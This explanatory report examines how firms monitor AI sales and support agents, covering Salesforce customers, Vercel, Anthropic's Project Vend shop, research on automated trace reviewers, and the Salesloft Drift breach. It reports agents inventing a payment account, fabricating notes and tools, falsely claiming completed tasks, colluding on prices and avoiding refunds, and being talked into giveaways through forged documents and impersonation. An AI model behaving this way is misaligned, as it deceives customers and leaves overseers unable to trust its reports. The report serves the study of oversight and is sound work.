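### What 1-800Accountant and Reddit report

Both companies describe support agents, not sales agents. 1-800Accountant, an American accounting firm for small businesses, uses Agentforce for tax questions and appointments. Its technology chief, Ryan Teeples, said in VentureBeat that the tools helped the firm diagnose issues that "would've otherwise gone undetected" and set guardrails in response, but he didn't specify any of the issues or guardrails.

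1-800Accountant's figures reflect the agent's performance more than the effect of monitoring. The agent resolved over 1,000 enquiries in its first 24 hours, before weekly groups of conversations could have led to any improvements. The claim that the firm can take on 40% more clients without seasonal staff is a projection. Salesforce's *1-800Accountant will resolve 70% of inquiries with Agentforce* lists the 70% figure among the results, although its headline is in the future tense.

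Reddit uses Agentforce to help advertisers and says the agent has deflected 46% of support cases. John Thompson, a vice president at Reddit, says that observing every interaction helps the company understand how the agent makes decisions, but he doesn't describe any change Reddit made as a result. Salesforce reports a 33% rise in deflection in a passage comparing the agent with Reddit's earlier chatbot, so the rise could be due to a better agent rather than monitoring.

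A deflection rate can also make an agent look better than it is. Read literally, Salesforce's definition of the rate includes customers who gave up, although its outcome chart shows them separately as abandoned. Reddit does not state which definition it uses.

### Vercel's inbound agent

Vercel, which sells hosting for websites and AI agents, built its own agent to handle enquiries from potential customers. According to Vercel, ten people used to sort these enquiries. Engineers watched the best of them work, then built the agent to research the company behind each enquiry, assess whether the lead is worth pursuing and draft an email. One person now does the work of ten, and the other nine moved to more complex sales work. A person approves each email before it goes out, so the agent isn't fully autonomous.

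Vercel's testing came closer to a full cycle than anything Salesforce describes. According to Tenex's *Build an AI Agent That Replaces 90% of Your Sales Team*, the builder, Drew Bredvick, ran the prompt on 90 days of past leads and revised it until its judgements matched the actual outcomes. The agent then judged live leads alongside the staff for about five weeks without acting on them. Tenex is a consultancy that sells similar projects, and its claim that the team shrank from 20 people to two conflicts with Vercel's own figures. The method is still sensible but has two weaknesses. Repeatedly revising a prompt on the same leads can fit it too closely to them, so some leads should be held back for a final test. Past results also show little about good leads that staff wrongly ignored, because few of those had a chance to become sales.

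Vercel's best salesperson reviewed every output from the company's agent for six weeks, according to SaaStr's report of a talk by Vercel's chief operating officer, Jeanne DeWitt Grosser. Grosser also warns that agents can quietly stop doing their job, and recommends that someone spend an hour or two a day reviewing output even after the agent works unsupervised.

*Vercel's AI Sales Agent* (Tunguz, 2025) quotes Grosser as saying that the share of leads that became sales opportunities stayed flat. That would be a good result with a tenth of the staff, but she gives no numbers. A flat rate also fits poorly with SaaStr's claim that the agent performs like a 90th-percentile salesperson, since replacing an average team with an agent that good should have raised conversion.

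The measure also depends partly on the agent's own judgement. Bredvick says AI tends to approve leads readily, and an agent that approves too many could keep this rate up while fewer opportunities become sales. Faster replies could also hide poorer judgement. Sales per enquiry would be a safer measure.

### Whether visibility made repairs faster

None of these accounts includes how long faults took to detect or, once detected, to repair, or compares teams with and without the tools. Vercel's six weeks was the time taken to develop and prove an agent, not to find and repair a fault.

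A fault that appears in the Help agent just after one test can run for about two weeks before the next. The agent handled 61,000 requests in one September week. At that rate, it would handle roughly 120,000 between tests, though the fault might affect only a few of them. Faster alerts on errors and delays were not due for general release until spring 2026, after 1-800Accountant and Reddit had reported their experiences.

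Salesforce's agents may well have improved because staff could see what the agents did, but staff also cleaned up data and rewrote prompts. A fair test would give two similar teams the same agent with the same planted faults. One team would have traces, scores and groups, and the other would have only transcripts, which any firm can keep. I expect traces would save more time in diagnosing faults than in detecting them, because a trace is most useful once someone suspects a problem in a particular conversation.

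### Records that developers can read and others cannot

Real Story Group's *From Agentic Pilot to Production, Part 4* argues that monitoring tools serve developers and leave out compliance, finance and marketing staff. A log may show that an agent spent 35% of a budget on a channel with a 25% limit, but not why, or which version of the limit it had. One client spent two days reconstructing such a decision, and by then the plan had gone out. Real Story Group, which sells advice on choosing these tools, names Agentforce among the products with this gap but does not say that this client used it.

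Salesforce's public claims suggest otherwise. In its launch announcement, Salesforce (2025) promises insight for "Every Team", and its guide *Agent Observability* promises "a clear audit trail of every decision an agent makes". The guide's next sentence, however, describes developers using the trail to find harmful behaviour and security weaknesses. Salesforce does not directly answer Real Story Group's criticism in either text.

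The criticism seems partly right for Agentforce. An administrator can read the session page without writing code, and sales staff can see the agent's emails on the timeline. But the reason shown beside a quality score explains why the automated reviewer gave that score, not why the agent made the offer. A finance manager asking who approved a discount needs a name, a limit and a date. Real Story Group suggests that buyers ask the vendor to show the log of a particular decision. A sales firm could pick a discounted order and ask someone from finance to find out, without a developer's help, who approved the price.

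## Anthropic's AI-run shop, before and after changes

Unlike Salesforce's accounts, Project Vend documents one agent's selling mistakes, the changes its operators made in response, and some results from afterwards. In this experiment, Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small shop for its staff in San Francisco. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, built the equipment and software and stocked the shelves.

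Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published on 27 June, covers the first phase, which ran from 13 March to 17 April according to Vedomosti's *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026). Anthropic published a second *Project Vend* report on 18 December 2025. Anthropic sells Claude, and Andon Labs' founders say in Latent Space's podcast interview *Reality* that Anthropic was one of their early customers. Both companies therefore benefit if the agent seems to improve, but neither depends on the shop's profits, and they describe its failures in detail.

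### The first shop and its records

The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad where customers paid. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 with instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It chose the stock, set prices at the checkout and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could search the web and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Its emails to wholesalers went instead to Andon Labs, which played their part.

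The most expensive mistake began when an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a small and very heavy block of metal. Others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without researching them, often below what the shop paid. The steepest fall in the shop's value followed a large purchase of these cubes. On Slack, each deal looks like a good sale unless someone compares the sale price with the purchase price, and Vedomosti reports that Claudius had no inventory system for looking up purchase prices.

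The Slack messages show how customers talked Claudius into discounts. It handed out many discount codes, let other customers use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes. It was offering them again within days, so anyone who had read only that conversation would have wrongly thought the problem was fixed.

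For a time, Claudius also told customers to send money to a made-up account on Venmo, a payment app. Anthropic does not report how long this went on or how many payments it affected. Ordinary software could have caught the error by comparing the account in each message with the shop's real one.

A missed sale was harder to detect. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15 a six-pack, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. There was no failed tool call, discount or complaint, so only someone reading the logs who knew the price of Irn-Bru would notice the missed sale.

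The agent's notes were the least reliable record. On 31 March Claudius described a conversation with a nonexistent person called Sarah at Andon Labs. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. Like the reports that SaaStr's agents wrote about their own work, such notes need checking against records the model did not write. Errors in them can also spread, because the agent rereads them later.

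### What Anthropic and Andon Labs changed

In the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The two companies also rewrote its instructions, added tools and gave it two colleagues: Seymour Cash, a manager, and Clothius, which designed and ordered the custom merchandise staff had been asking for. The table matches the main changes to the earlier faults. Anthropic says the payment links were for collecting money before ordering, and does not connect them to the invented Venmo account. But a link created by software would also mean the model did not have to write out account details.

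| Fault in the first phase | Change | Result in the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes sold below cost | Purchase cost always visible; price research before each quote | Some types of cube made a profit |
| Over-optimistic delivery times | Web browser; delivery check before each quote | Longer, more realistic waits |
| Discounts and gifts under persuasion | Better instructions; manager agent | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many gifts, but more refunds and store credits |
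| Poor memory of customers and orders | Customer database; reminders | No separate result |
| Invented payment account | Payment links | No separate result |

The shop had far fewer weeks with a negative profit margin as the second phase went on. But Anthropic wrote in December that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product, and as a result it quoted higher prices and longer delivery times. But the model could ignore this instruction, which it could not do with a guardrail that held back any quote below cost.

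### A manager that approved eight requests in nine

Seymour Cash, another Claude agent, set Claudius sales targets and ruled on its requests to treat customers leniently. It refused more than 100 of these requests and approved about eight times as many. That ratio alone does not prove that Seymour was too lenient, because some customers may have deserved a refund. To find out, a person would have to judge a random sample of the 900 or more requests without seeing Seymour's answers.

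The number of discounts fell by about 80% after Seymour arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic does not publish the amounts, so the figures in this example are invented. If the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $3 and 10 refunds of $20 each month, they would have cost it $500. After the change, 20 discounts and 30 refunds of the same sizes would cost $660. A dashboard that counted only discounts would show a large improvement while the shop lost more money. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Seymour.

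It also says that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. A second check works best when its mistakes are independent of the first's. If the seller wrongly accepts 30% of unjustified requests, and a manager with the same error rate makes its mistakes independently, 9% get past both. If the same requests fool both agents, 30% still get through. For two copies of a model that learned to please users, the rate is probably somewhere in between.

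An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent objected, and Seymour drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound before another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. This is weak evidence of a blind spot specific to Claude, since most human shop managers wouldn't know that law either. The overnight conversations in which the two agents congratulated each other on "eternal transcendence" are better evidence, because a supervisor should have ended them and Seymour joined in.

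Seymour's job may also have made it lenient. Its targets included selling 100 items in a week, and a manager under pressure to sell has a reason to approve concessions that keep customers happy. It was also careless with figures. One message gave a revenue target of $15,000, sales so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, but the gap was $12,350.80. Testing a different model in the same job, with the same requests, would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of the role, but neither company reports doing this.

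### What Andon Labs' staff could read

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines at several AI and related companies, with over 500 users and total sales of just over $14,000. At that size, staff could read almost every customer conversation, but they could not keep up with the agents' reasoning, tool calls and messages to one another.

Andon Labs used other models to read the rest. Some looked for obvious misbehaviour in real time, in short overlapping stretches of messages, and others later searched much longer stretches. Using short stretches saves money, but they often lack the context needed to tell whether a statement is true. For example, an agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a script that filled a shopping cart on Amazon, and when an employee asked for details, it gave a name and a list of inputs. The conversation is consistent throughout, and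 the script's absence is clear only from the list of the agent's actual tools.

The most useful checks came just before an agent's action took effect outside the company. Someone created a Slack profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The software had given the agent only users' names, so it couldn't tell the two accounts apart. No order went out, because a person still had to complete each purchase. Human review also stopped an email in which an agent asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms for a customer with a fake budget of $1 million.

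Reading conversations did not prevent a sale called Happy Hour, in which an agent accepted $1,000 for $50,000 of store credit and then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of that credit. The agent still listed the purchase as a "major cash injection" in its alert to Andon Labs, and later cancelled the Happy Hour orders. Technology company staff testing a vending machine could laugh off the cancellation, but a paying customer might have insisted on the deal, as Zack Giacomelli did with BMW Toronto.

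### Journalists try both versions

Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of tricking the agent, so in November 2025 the company gave both versions to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025) describes the result, and the details below come from the reprint in To Vima.

The first version followed its rules while only a few people used it. Then almost 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One cited an invented company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, and every price dropped to zero. The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, took over after a week and for a while refused price cuts and special requests. A reporter then produced forged board papers that suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted sales for profit. Claudius passed the news to Seymour, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything was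 free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because too many messages had built up in the text it had to process. That may be right, but even with a shorter history, neither agent would have known whether the papers were genuine. A manager that learns of a dispute through the seller and sees only the customer's documents is unlikely to discover a forgery. The shop's owners could instead have stored Seymour's authority in ordinary software that only a named person could change.

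Human approval did not stop every bad purchase at the newspaper. Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a Hebrew version of the article, adds that a person first had to approve each order and that Claudius could later spend up to $80 at a time. Yet Claudius obtained a PlayStation 5, which costs several times that. Either someone approved the console or the limit failed, and a log of approvals would show which.

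### How far the comparison goes

The shop did better in its second phase, but the reports don't show which change was responsible. The model changed twice, the instructions and tools also changed, and the companies kept adjusting the system, so Anthropic says there was no clear boundary between the phases. New machines opened in New York and London, and the profit chart combines all the locations. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made it much easier to profit from tungsten cubes. Customers also grew tired of asking for discounts, which would have raised profits even if Claudius had stayed the same.

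Andon Labs reported on 28 August that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit. By then some ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and in one deployment two agents had worked under a chief executive agent for months. The structure suggests that this deployment was Anthropic's shop. If so, neither the chief executive agent nor the first model upgrade had been enough to make the shop meaningfully profitable.

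I am fairly confident that showing Claudius the purchase cost helped, because the agent had needed that number and lacked it. The compulsory checks probably helped too, since quotes changed in the expected direction. I am much less sure how the changes affected overall profit.

Andon Labs could separate some of these causes using messages it already has. It could run 200 old price requests through eight versions of the agent, one for each combination of old or new model, hidden or visible cost, and optional or compulsory research. Software could then count the quotes below cost across the 1,600 runs. This method suits single quotes better than haggling, where a customer's next message depends on the agent's last one. To test haggling, the firm would need to assign new customers at random, as the Javo trial did.

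The newspaper test came closest to comparing the two versions on new customers, and both ended up giving everything away. But the test may understate the improvement, because the same journalists tested the old version first and had a week's practice before they tried the new one. They were also trying to break the agent. An ordinary shop has fewer customers with the time to forge board papers, though some may have far more to gain than the journalists did.

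### Larger shops and different faults

Andon Labs has since expanded, and by June it was running AI-managed stores and cafés, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes one of them, Andon Market, where an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and prices while human attendants serve customers. At the company's café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The baristas later put Mona's strangest orders on a shelf for customers to see. An order for eggs looks normal in a log, so it took someone who knew the kitchen to spot the problem.

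Newer models also make the opposite kind of mistake in Andon Labs' simulated vending business. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000, but also fixed prices with its competitors and sent them to expensive suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later test in which Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182 after the competing models began coordinating their prices. The founders' interview with Latent Space also covers models lying and avoiding refunds.

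These are simulations, and real customers might provoke different behaviour. But a firm that based its monitoring on Claudius's failures would watch for discounts, gifts and losses, and an agent that fixes prices and withholds refunds would look excellent by those measures. When the firm upgrades the model, it should also track unpaid refunds and false statements to customers and suppliers.

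## Tests of the models and people who review agent records

Andon Labs used language models to read the agent records its staff had no time to read, and Salesforce's tools score conversations in a similar way. An automated reviewer like this can detect that a conversation went wrong, or it can find the faulty step once somebody knows there is one. Wang and colleagues treat these two tasks as separate stages of running an agent, and researchers mostly test them separately.

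### Finding the step that went wrong

Research on the second job largely starts from two benchmarks published in 2025. The first, Who&When, comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) and contains 184 failures by teams of AI agents answering research questions. The reviewer is told that the team failed and has to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, but the right step in only 14.2%.

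*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder test, built at the testing company Patronus AI. The reviewer has to find and classify every error in a trace, and the 148 traces contain 841 errors. The best model scored 11% for identifying both the location and the type of error correctly.

Newer models do better but still miss about half of the decisive steps. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 126 of the Who&When failures. GPT-5.5 did best, identifying the decisive step in 45% of them, compared with 12% for random guessing. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, tested separately, scored between 45% and 50%.

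Incomplete records explain part of the shortfall. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers could not reliably diagnose at least 21% of these failures from the logs. They collected 220 failed runs with complete traces and also gave the reviewer the correct answer to each task. The reviewer found the responsible component in 66% of runs and the decisive step in 30%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, it found the decisive step in 17%. A firm that stores only its agent's outgoing messages could therefore lose a large share of the diagnoses that complete records would allow.

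*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a survey of 90 studies that full traces do not guarantee an answer either. In the constructed BMW trace, for example, the source of the figure remained unclear.

The best 2026 results on TRAIL come from Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, who work for Deepchecks, a vendor of evaluation tools. They had GPT-5.4 judge each span separately instead of reading the whole trace at once:

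| GPT-5.4's method | Research tasks: right span | Research tasks: right span and type | Programming tasks: right span | Programming tasks: right span and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 29% | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| One span at a time | 82% | 62% | 86% | 64% |

These percentages are the share of the reviewer's flags that were correct, not the share of errors it found. A reviewer that raised only one flag per trace, and was always right, would score 100% but miss more than four-fifths of the errors. The comparison may also favour the second method simply because a model that reads the whole trace has to copy out the span's long identifier correctly, whereas software that submits one span at a time already has it. Judging spans separately still looks promising, but it costs more. An average TRAIL trace has 13 spans, so the firm pays for at least 13 model calls instead of one.

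Who&When and similar tests also assume a single decisive error, but *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) points out that small errors can accumulate. In the constructed BMW trace, a clearer staff note, a correct reading of that note or a tighter guardrail would each have prevented the offer. If the firm fixed only the step named as the cause, the other two weaknesses would remain.

### Noticing that anything went wrong

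In most of these tests, the reviewer starts with a failed run. A sales firm usually doesn't know which of its conversations failed, especially when the agent told the customer it had succeeded. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agent failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those it claimed success, for example by confirming a refund that the database did not contain.

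Five language models then reviewed a sample. Advani measured them by AUROC, the probability that a reviewer gives a randomly chosen failure a higher fault score than a randomly chosen success. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The best result was 0.64, and giving the models the full task specification did not improve it. The models tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. Hiding that message raised the best model's score from 0.58 to 0.64. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may do better.

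A simple classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Advani also reports that it finds four to eight times as many false claims of success as the best language model for the same number of flags. That comparison is unfair because false claims made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and about 45% of the language model's, judging by the published rates. When 45% of conversations contain false claims, even a perfect reviewer that flags 10% of all conversations finds only 22% of the false claims, and the language model found 13%. AUROC does not depend on the share of conversations with false claims, so the gap between the classifier's 0.83 and the language model's 0.64 is better evidence for the classifier.

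Comparing a claim with the facts is more reliable than judging how a conversation reads. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two automated reviewers labelled the behaviour of agents whose tools had failed. Their agreement was 0.58 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.91 when they instead compared the agent's answer with a known correct one. A sales firm rarely has a correct answer for a whole conversation, but software can check whether an order exists when the agent says it has placed one.

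The agent closest to a sales agent in these studies takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Zhang, Wang and Lei, who work for the company that makes the agent, tested it on generated conversations instead of real customers (*Catching One in Five*, 2026). In one batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects, but the automated check that decides whether a conversation passes flagged none.

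Most of this failure came from how the company had connected its software. The check relied only on crashes and a few fixed rules, and did not use the automated reviewer's notes. The reviewer had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes concerned the shopping cart or the customer's confirmation of the order. The reviewer's form had only three categories, and 113 of the 114 notes ended up under "brand voice".

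Zhang, Wang and Lei conclude that the model often detects the defect but the software discards the observation. They probably overstate how well the model detects defects. When two people read 80 of the test conversations, one marked 19% as defective and the other 11%, whereas the model wrote bug notes on 57% of its set. If the two sets are comparable, most of the notes were false alarms. A check that failed every conversation with a bug note would have failed more than half of all conversations.

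### False alarms when faults are rare

SaaStr reported 402,000 interactions for its inbound agent. Suppose a sales agent has that many conversations, one in 1,000 contains a fault, and an automated reviewer catches 90% of faults but wrongly flags 2% of sound conversations.

The reviewer flags 362 of the 402 faulty conversations and misses 40. It also flags 8,032, or 2%, of the 401,598 sound ones. Although the reviewer is right about 98% of all conversations, only 4% of its 8,394 alarms are real, because sound conversations outnumber faulty ones by about a thousand to one.

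The assumed reviewer is better than the classifier Advani tested. When set to flag a tenth of conversations, that classifier found 72% of the false claims and wrongly flagged about 5% of the conversations without any. At those rates, it would flag roughly 22,000 of the 402,000 conversations, and about 290 of those would contain a false claim.

A second automated reviewer can shorten the queue. The figures in the table apply if the second reviewer is as accurate as the first and a person needs three minutes for each remaining alarm.

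| Rule for raising an alarm | Alarms | Real | Faults missed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer flags it | 8,394 | 362 (4%) | 40 | 420 hours |
| Both flag it, independent errors | 486 | 326 (67%) | 76 | 24 hours |
| Both flag it, second repeats half of the false alarms | 4,342 | 326 (8%) | 76 | 217 hours |
| Either flags it, independent errors | 16,301 | 398 (2%) | 4 | 815 hours |

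Requiring both reviewers to agree saves almost 400 hours of reading if their errors are independent. It adds little computing, because the second reviewer reads only the 8,394 alarms. At about four seconds per call, the time Advani gives for a language model, this takes about nine hours, and many calls can run at once. The larger drawback is that 36 more faults are missed. If each missed fault is a wrong price on a chair, the saving may be worth it, but a firm selling cars might prefer to read more alarms.

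Two reviewers that run on similar models are unlikely to make independent errors, as the shared blind spots of Claudius and its manager suggested. The third row shows how much of the benefit of a second reviewer is then lost. A second check that uses different evidence, such as the price list or the order system, is less likely to repeat the first check's mistakes.

The number of alarms is also a poor guide to the number of faults. Zhang, Wang and Lei discuss a standard correction for this, the Rogan–Gladen formula:

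true fault rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (2.088% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 0.1%, the correct answer. But if the reviewer flags 2.1% of sound conversations and the firm assumes 2%, the estimate rises to 0.21%, about twice the true rate. The firm would have to know the false-alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. If the check flags nothing, as with the ordering agent, the formula cannot recover the true rate.

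### How well people review

The two people who read the ordering agent's conversations agreed on 72 of 80, or 90%. Because defects were rare, they would have agreed on 74% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.61. The first reader marked 15 conversations as defective. The second marked nine, including eight of those 15, and so found only about half of what the first did, although both worked carefully from the same written definitions.

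Experts also disagree about what caused a failure. Chen and colleagues' annotators scored 0.72 for agreement on the responsible component and 0.64 for agreement on the decisive step, using a measure similar to kappa, before they discussed the uncertain cases. The three experts who labelled failures for Who&When were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels. They spent a total of 84 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. Three minutes may be enough to recognise a wrong price, but finding its cause can take much longer.

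These reviewers were reading for research, and their task was to find faults. A person working through the 8,394 alarms would find about 22 false ones for each real one, or one real fault every 70 minutes. Psychologists have long found that people miss rare targets more often than common ones, though mainly in searches of images such as X-rays. The same may happen with conversations, and the firm could not detect it from the person's overall accuracy, because someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 96% of the time.

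Approving an agent's requests has the same weakness. If one request in 1,000 is bad, an employee who always clicks "approve" is right 99.9% of the time. At 50 requests a day, a bad one arrives about once a month, and by then the employee may be approving requests out of habit. The email that SaaStr's 10K sent from a banned address shows that approval can fail, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

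A firm can measure how often employees approve bad requests by adding known bad ones to the queue, with software that prevents them from taking effect. If an employee approves four of ten, the firm learns much more than it would from a month of ordinary approvals. It can do the same with alarms. The test requests should appear at irregular times and look like real ones, or employees will learn to recognise them.

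### Why logged reasoning may not give the real cause

The reasoning an agent writes before it acts helps reviewers find faults. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested three models on 311 traces from an agent that played a text game. With the reasoning included, the models found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of traces. Without it, their scores fell by more than 40 percentage points.

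But text that helps to locate an error can still mislead a reader about its cause. In these runs, the benchmark's creators caused every error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. One agent declared that a book was ready to be placed, although an earlier step had recorded that the book was not there. Someone reading the log would probably conclude that the agent had lost track of the book, not that an added instruction had caused the error.

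Advani found a less artificial example in Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. It claimed success in 79% of its failed customer-service runs, the highest share of the eight models. It tended to reason that the requested action should have worked, without checking the database. This is one model on one benchmark, but it shows why a log with more reasoning is not necessarily better evidence.

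An agent's stated reason may not be what caused its action. Quinn might have written "staff approved $27,162.79" even if it took the figure from the loan balance rather than a staff note. To test the explanation, an investigator could rerun the conversation several times without the note. If the offer stayed the same, the note was probably not the cause. When Chen and colleagues let a reviewer rerun agents in a similar way, its score for finding the step rose from 30% to 33%.

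An agent may also evade a monitor deliberately, so a firm should not rely only on text that the agent wrote.

### Reviewers that go out of date

A firm can train a reviewer model on faults it has already found, but the model may learn to spot something that coincides with those faults. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the text-game traces, and both found the faulty step at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-4.1. However, the trained models had learned to look for the place where the logged reasoning stopped, which in almost all of these traces was the planted error. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most nine.

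A reviewer with a good average can also do poorly on the faults that matter. On another benchmark, with 163 failures, a word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each located 50.3% of the errors. The classifier found 66% of the errors that researchers had planted but only 20% of those that agents had made on their own, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the agents' own. The planted errors came largely from different kinds of task than the agents' own, which may explain part of the gap. A sales firm that tests reviewers only on invented wrong discounts could choose the one that is worse at finding the errors its agents actually make.

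Changes in the business have a similar effect. The score of Advani's classifier fell to 0.70 or below when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new business raised the score back to about 0.8. A classifier trained on conversations by 2024 models scored 0.73 or less on conversations by newer models, so replacing the sales agent's model can make an unchanged reviewer perform worse.

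The reviewer's model changes too, and a newer version is not always better at reviewing. When reading whole TRAIL traces of research tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro put 55% of its flags in the right place, compared with 26% for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude's share rose from 20% with Sonnet 3.7 to 34% with Sonnet 4.6. The older scores come from Patronus AI and the newer ones from Deepchecks, so differences in set-up may account for some of these changes.

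If an update raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 3%, the 402,000 conversations produce 12,410 alarms instead of 8,394. A manager watching the dashboard would see reported faults rise by almost half, although the sales agent had not changed.

### Checking the reviewer and limiting what it can miss

The firm needs a fixed set of labelled conversations to tell a change in the reviewer from a change in the sales agent. The set might contain 100 faulty and 1,000 sound conversations, each labelled by two people working separately. The firm would test every new version of the reviewer on this set before putting that version into use, and store the version with each score. If the reviewer catches 90 of the 100 faults, the 95% interval for its catch rate is about 83% to 94%. If it flags 20 of the 1,000 sound conversations, the interval for its false alarm rate is 1.3% to 3.1%. These intervals are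 narrow enough to reveal a serious decline, but too wide to correct the fault rate with the formula above.

If one conversation in 1,000 contains a fault, the firm cannot collect 100 faulty examples by reading conversations at random. It can take them from complaints, corrected invoices and confirmed alarms, and plant faults of types it has not yet seen. The firm should add new examples every month and keep some of them away from whoever adjusts the reviewer.

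People who audit random conversations in full may also notice a kind of fault that nobody thought to put in the labelled set. But they still miss rare faults. In the example, the 40 missed faults are among 393,606 conversations without an alarm, so a person spending three minutes on each conversation would need about 490 hours on average to find one.

Actions that the firm cannot reverse still need a hard limit outside the model. For example, the ordering agent's software could refuse to place an order unless the cart matched the last summary the customer confirmed. This rule works the same way in every conversation.

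Simple rules cannot recognise every promise, especially one that names no figure. To catch the promises that rules miss, the firm could let the automated reviewer hold a suspicious message until a person has read it. At the assumed rates, this would delay about one conversation in 48, nearly all of them false alarms, and the 40 faults the reviewer misses would still reach customers.

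## The Salesloft Drift breach and actions missing from the agent's own logs

An automated reviewer can find only the faults that appear in the records it reads. In August 2025, attackers copied data from the Salesforce systems of hundreds of companies, using access that those companies had given to Drift, an AI chat agent for business websites. A reviewer that read every conversation Drift had that month would not have found the theft.

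### How the attackers got the data

Drift is a chat agent owned by Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. It chats with visitors to a client's website and exchanges data with the client's other systems, often including Salesforce. It connects to those systems with OAuth tokens, strings of characters that take the place of a password. An administrator approves the connection once, Salesforce issues the token, and any program that presents the token gets the access meant for Drift.

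Clari/Salesloft's security notices page, *Trust Center*, dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September 2025. Between March and June, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code and added a guest user. They then entered Drift's systems on Amazon Web Services and took Drift customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account, and the final summary of the investigation doesn't explain it either.

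The attackers used the tokens from 8 to 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's threat intelligence team. They exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens.

Salesloft first said that the breach affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. Salesloft hired Mandiant, an investigations firm owned by Google, so the two main accounts of the breach are not fully independent.

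Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. This is the best available figure, but it is not a count of confirmed thefts. *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* (Dissent, 2025) reports the attackers' claim that they took 1.5 billion records from 760 companies. The attackers had a reason to exaggerate because they were trying to extort money from the victims. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* later repeated both numbers as fact.

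The TechRadar article describes a similar breach in November 2025 through Gainsight, another product that connects to Salesforce. CyberScoop reports that Google knew of more than 200 Salesforce systems potentially affected by that breach. One of the attackers said they got into Gainsight using secrets stolen through Drift. If so, the first theft was still causing harm long after Salesloft cancelled the tokens.

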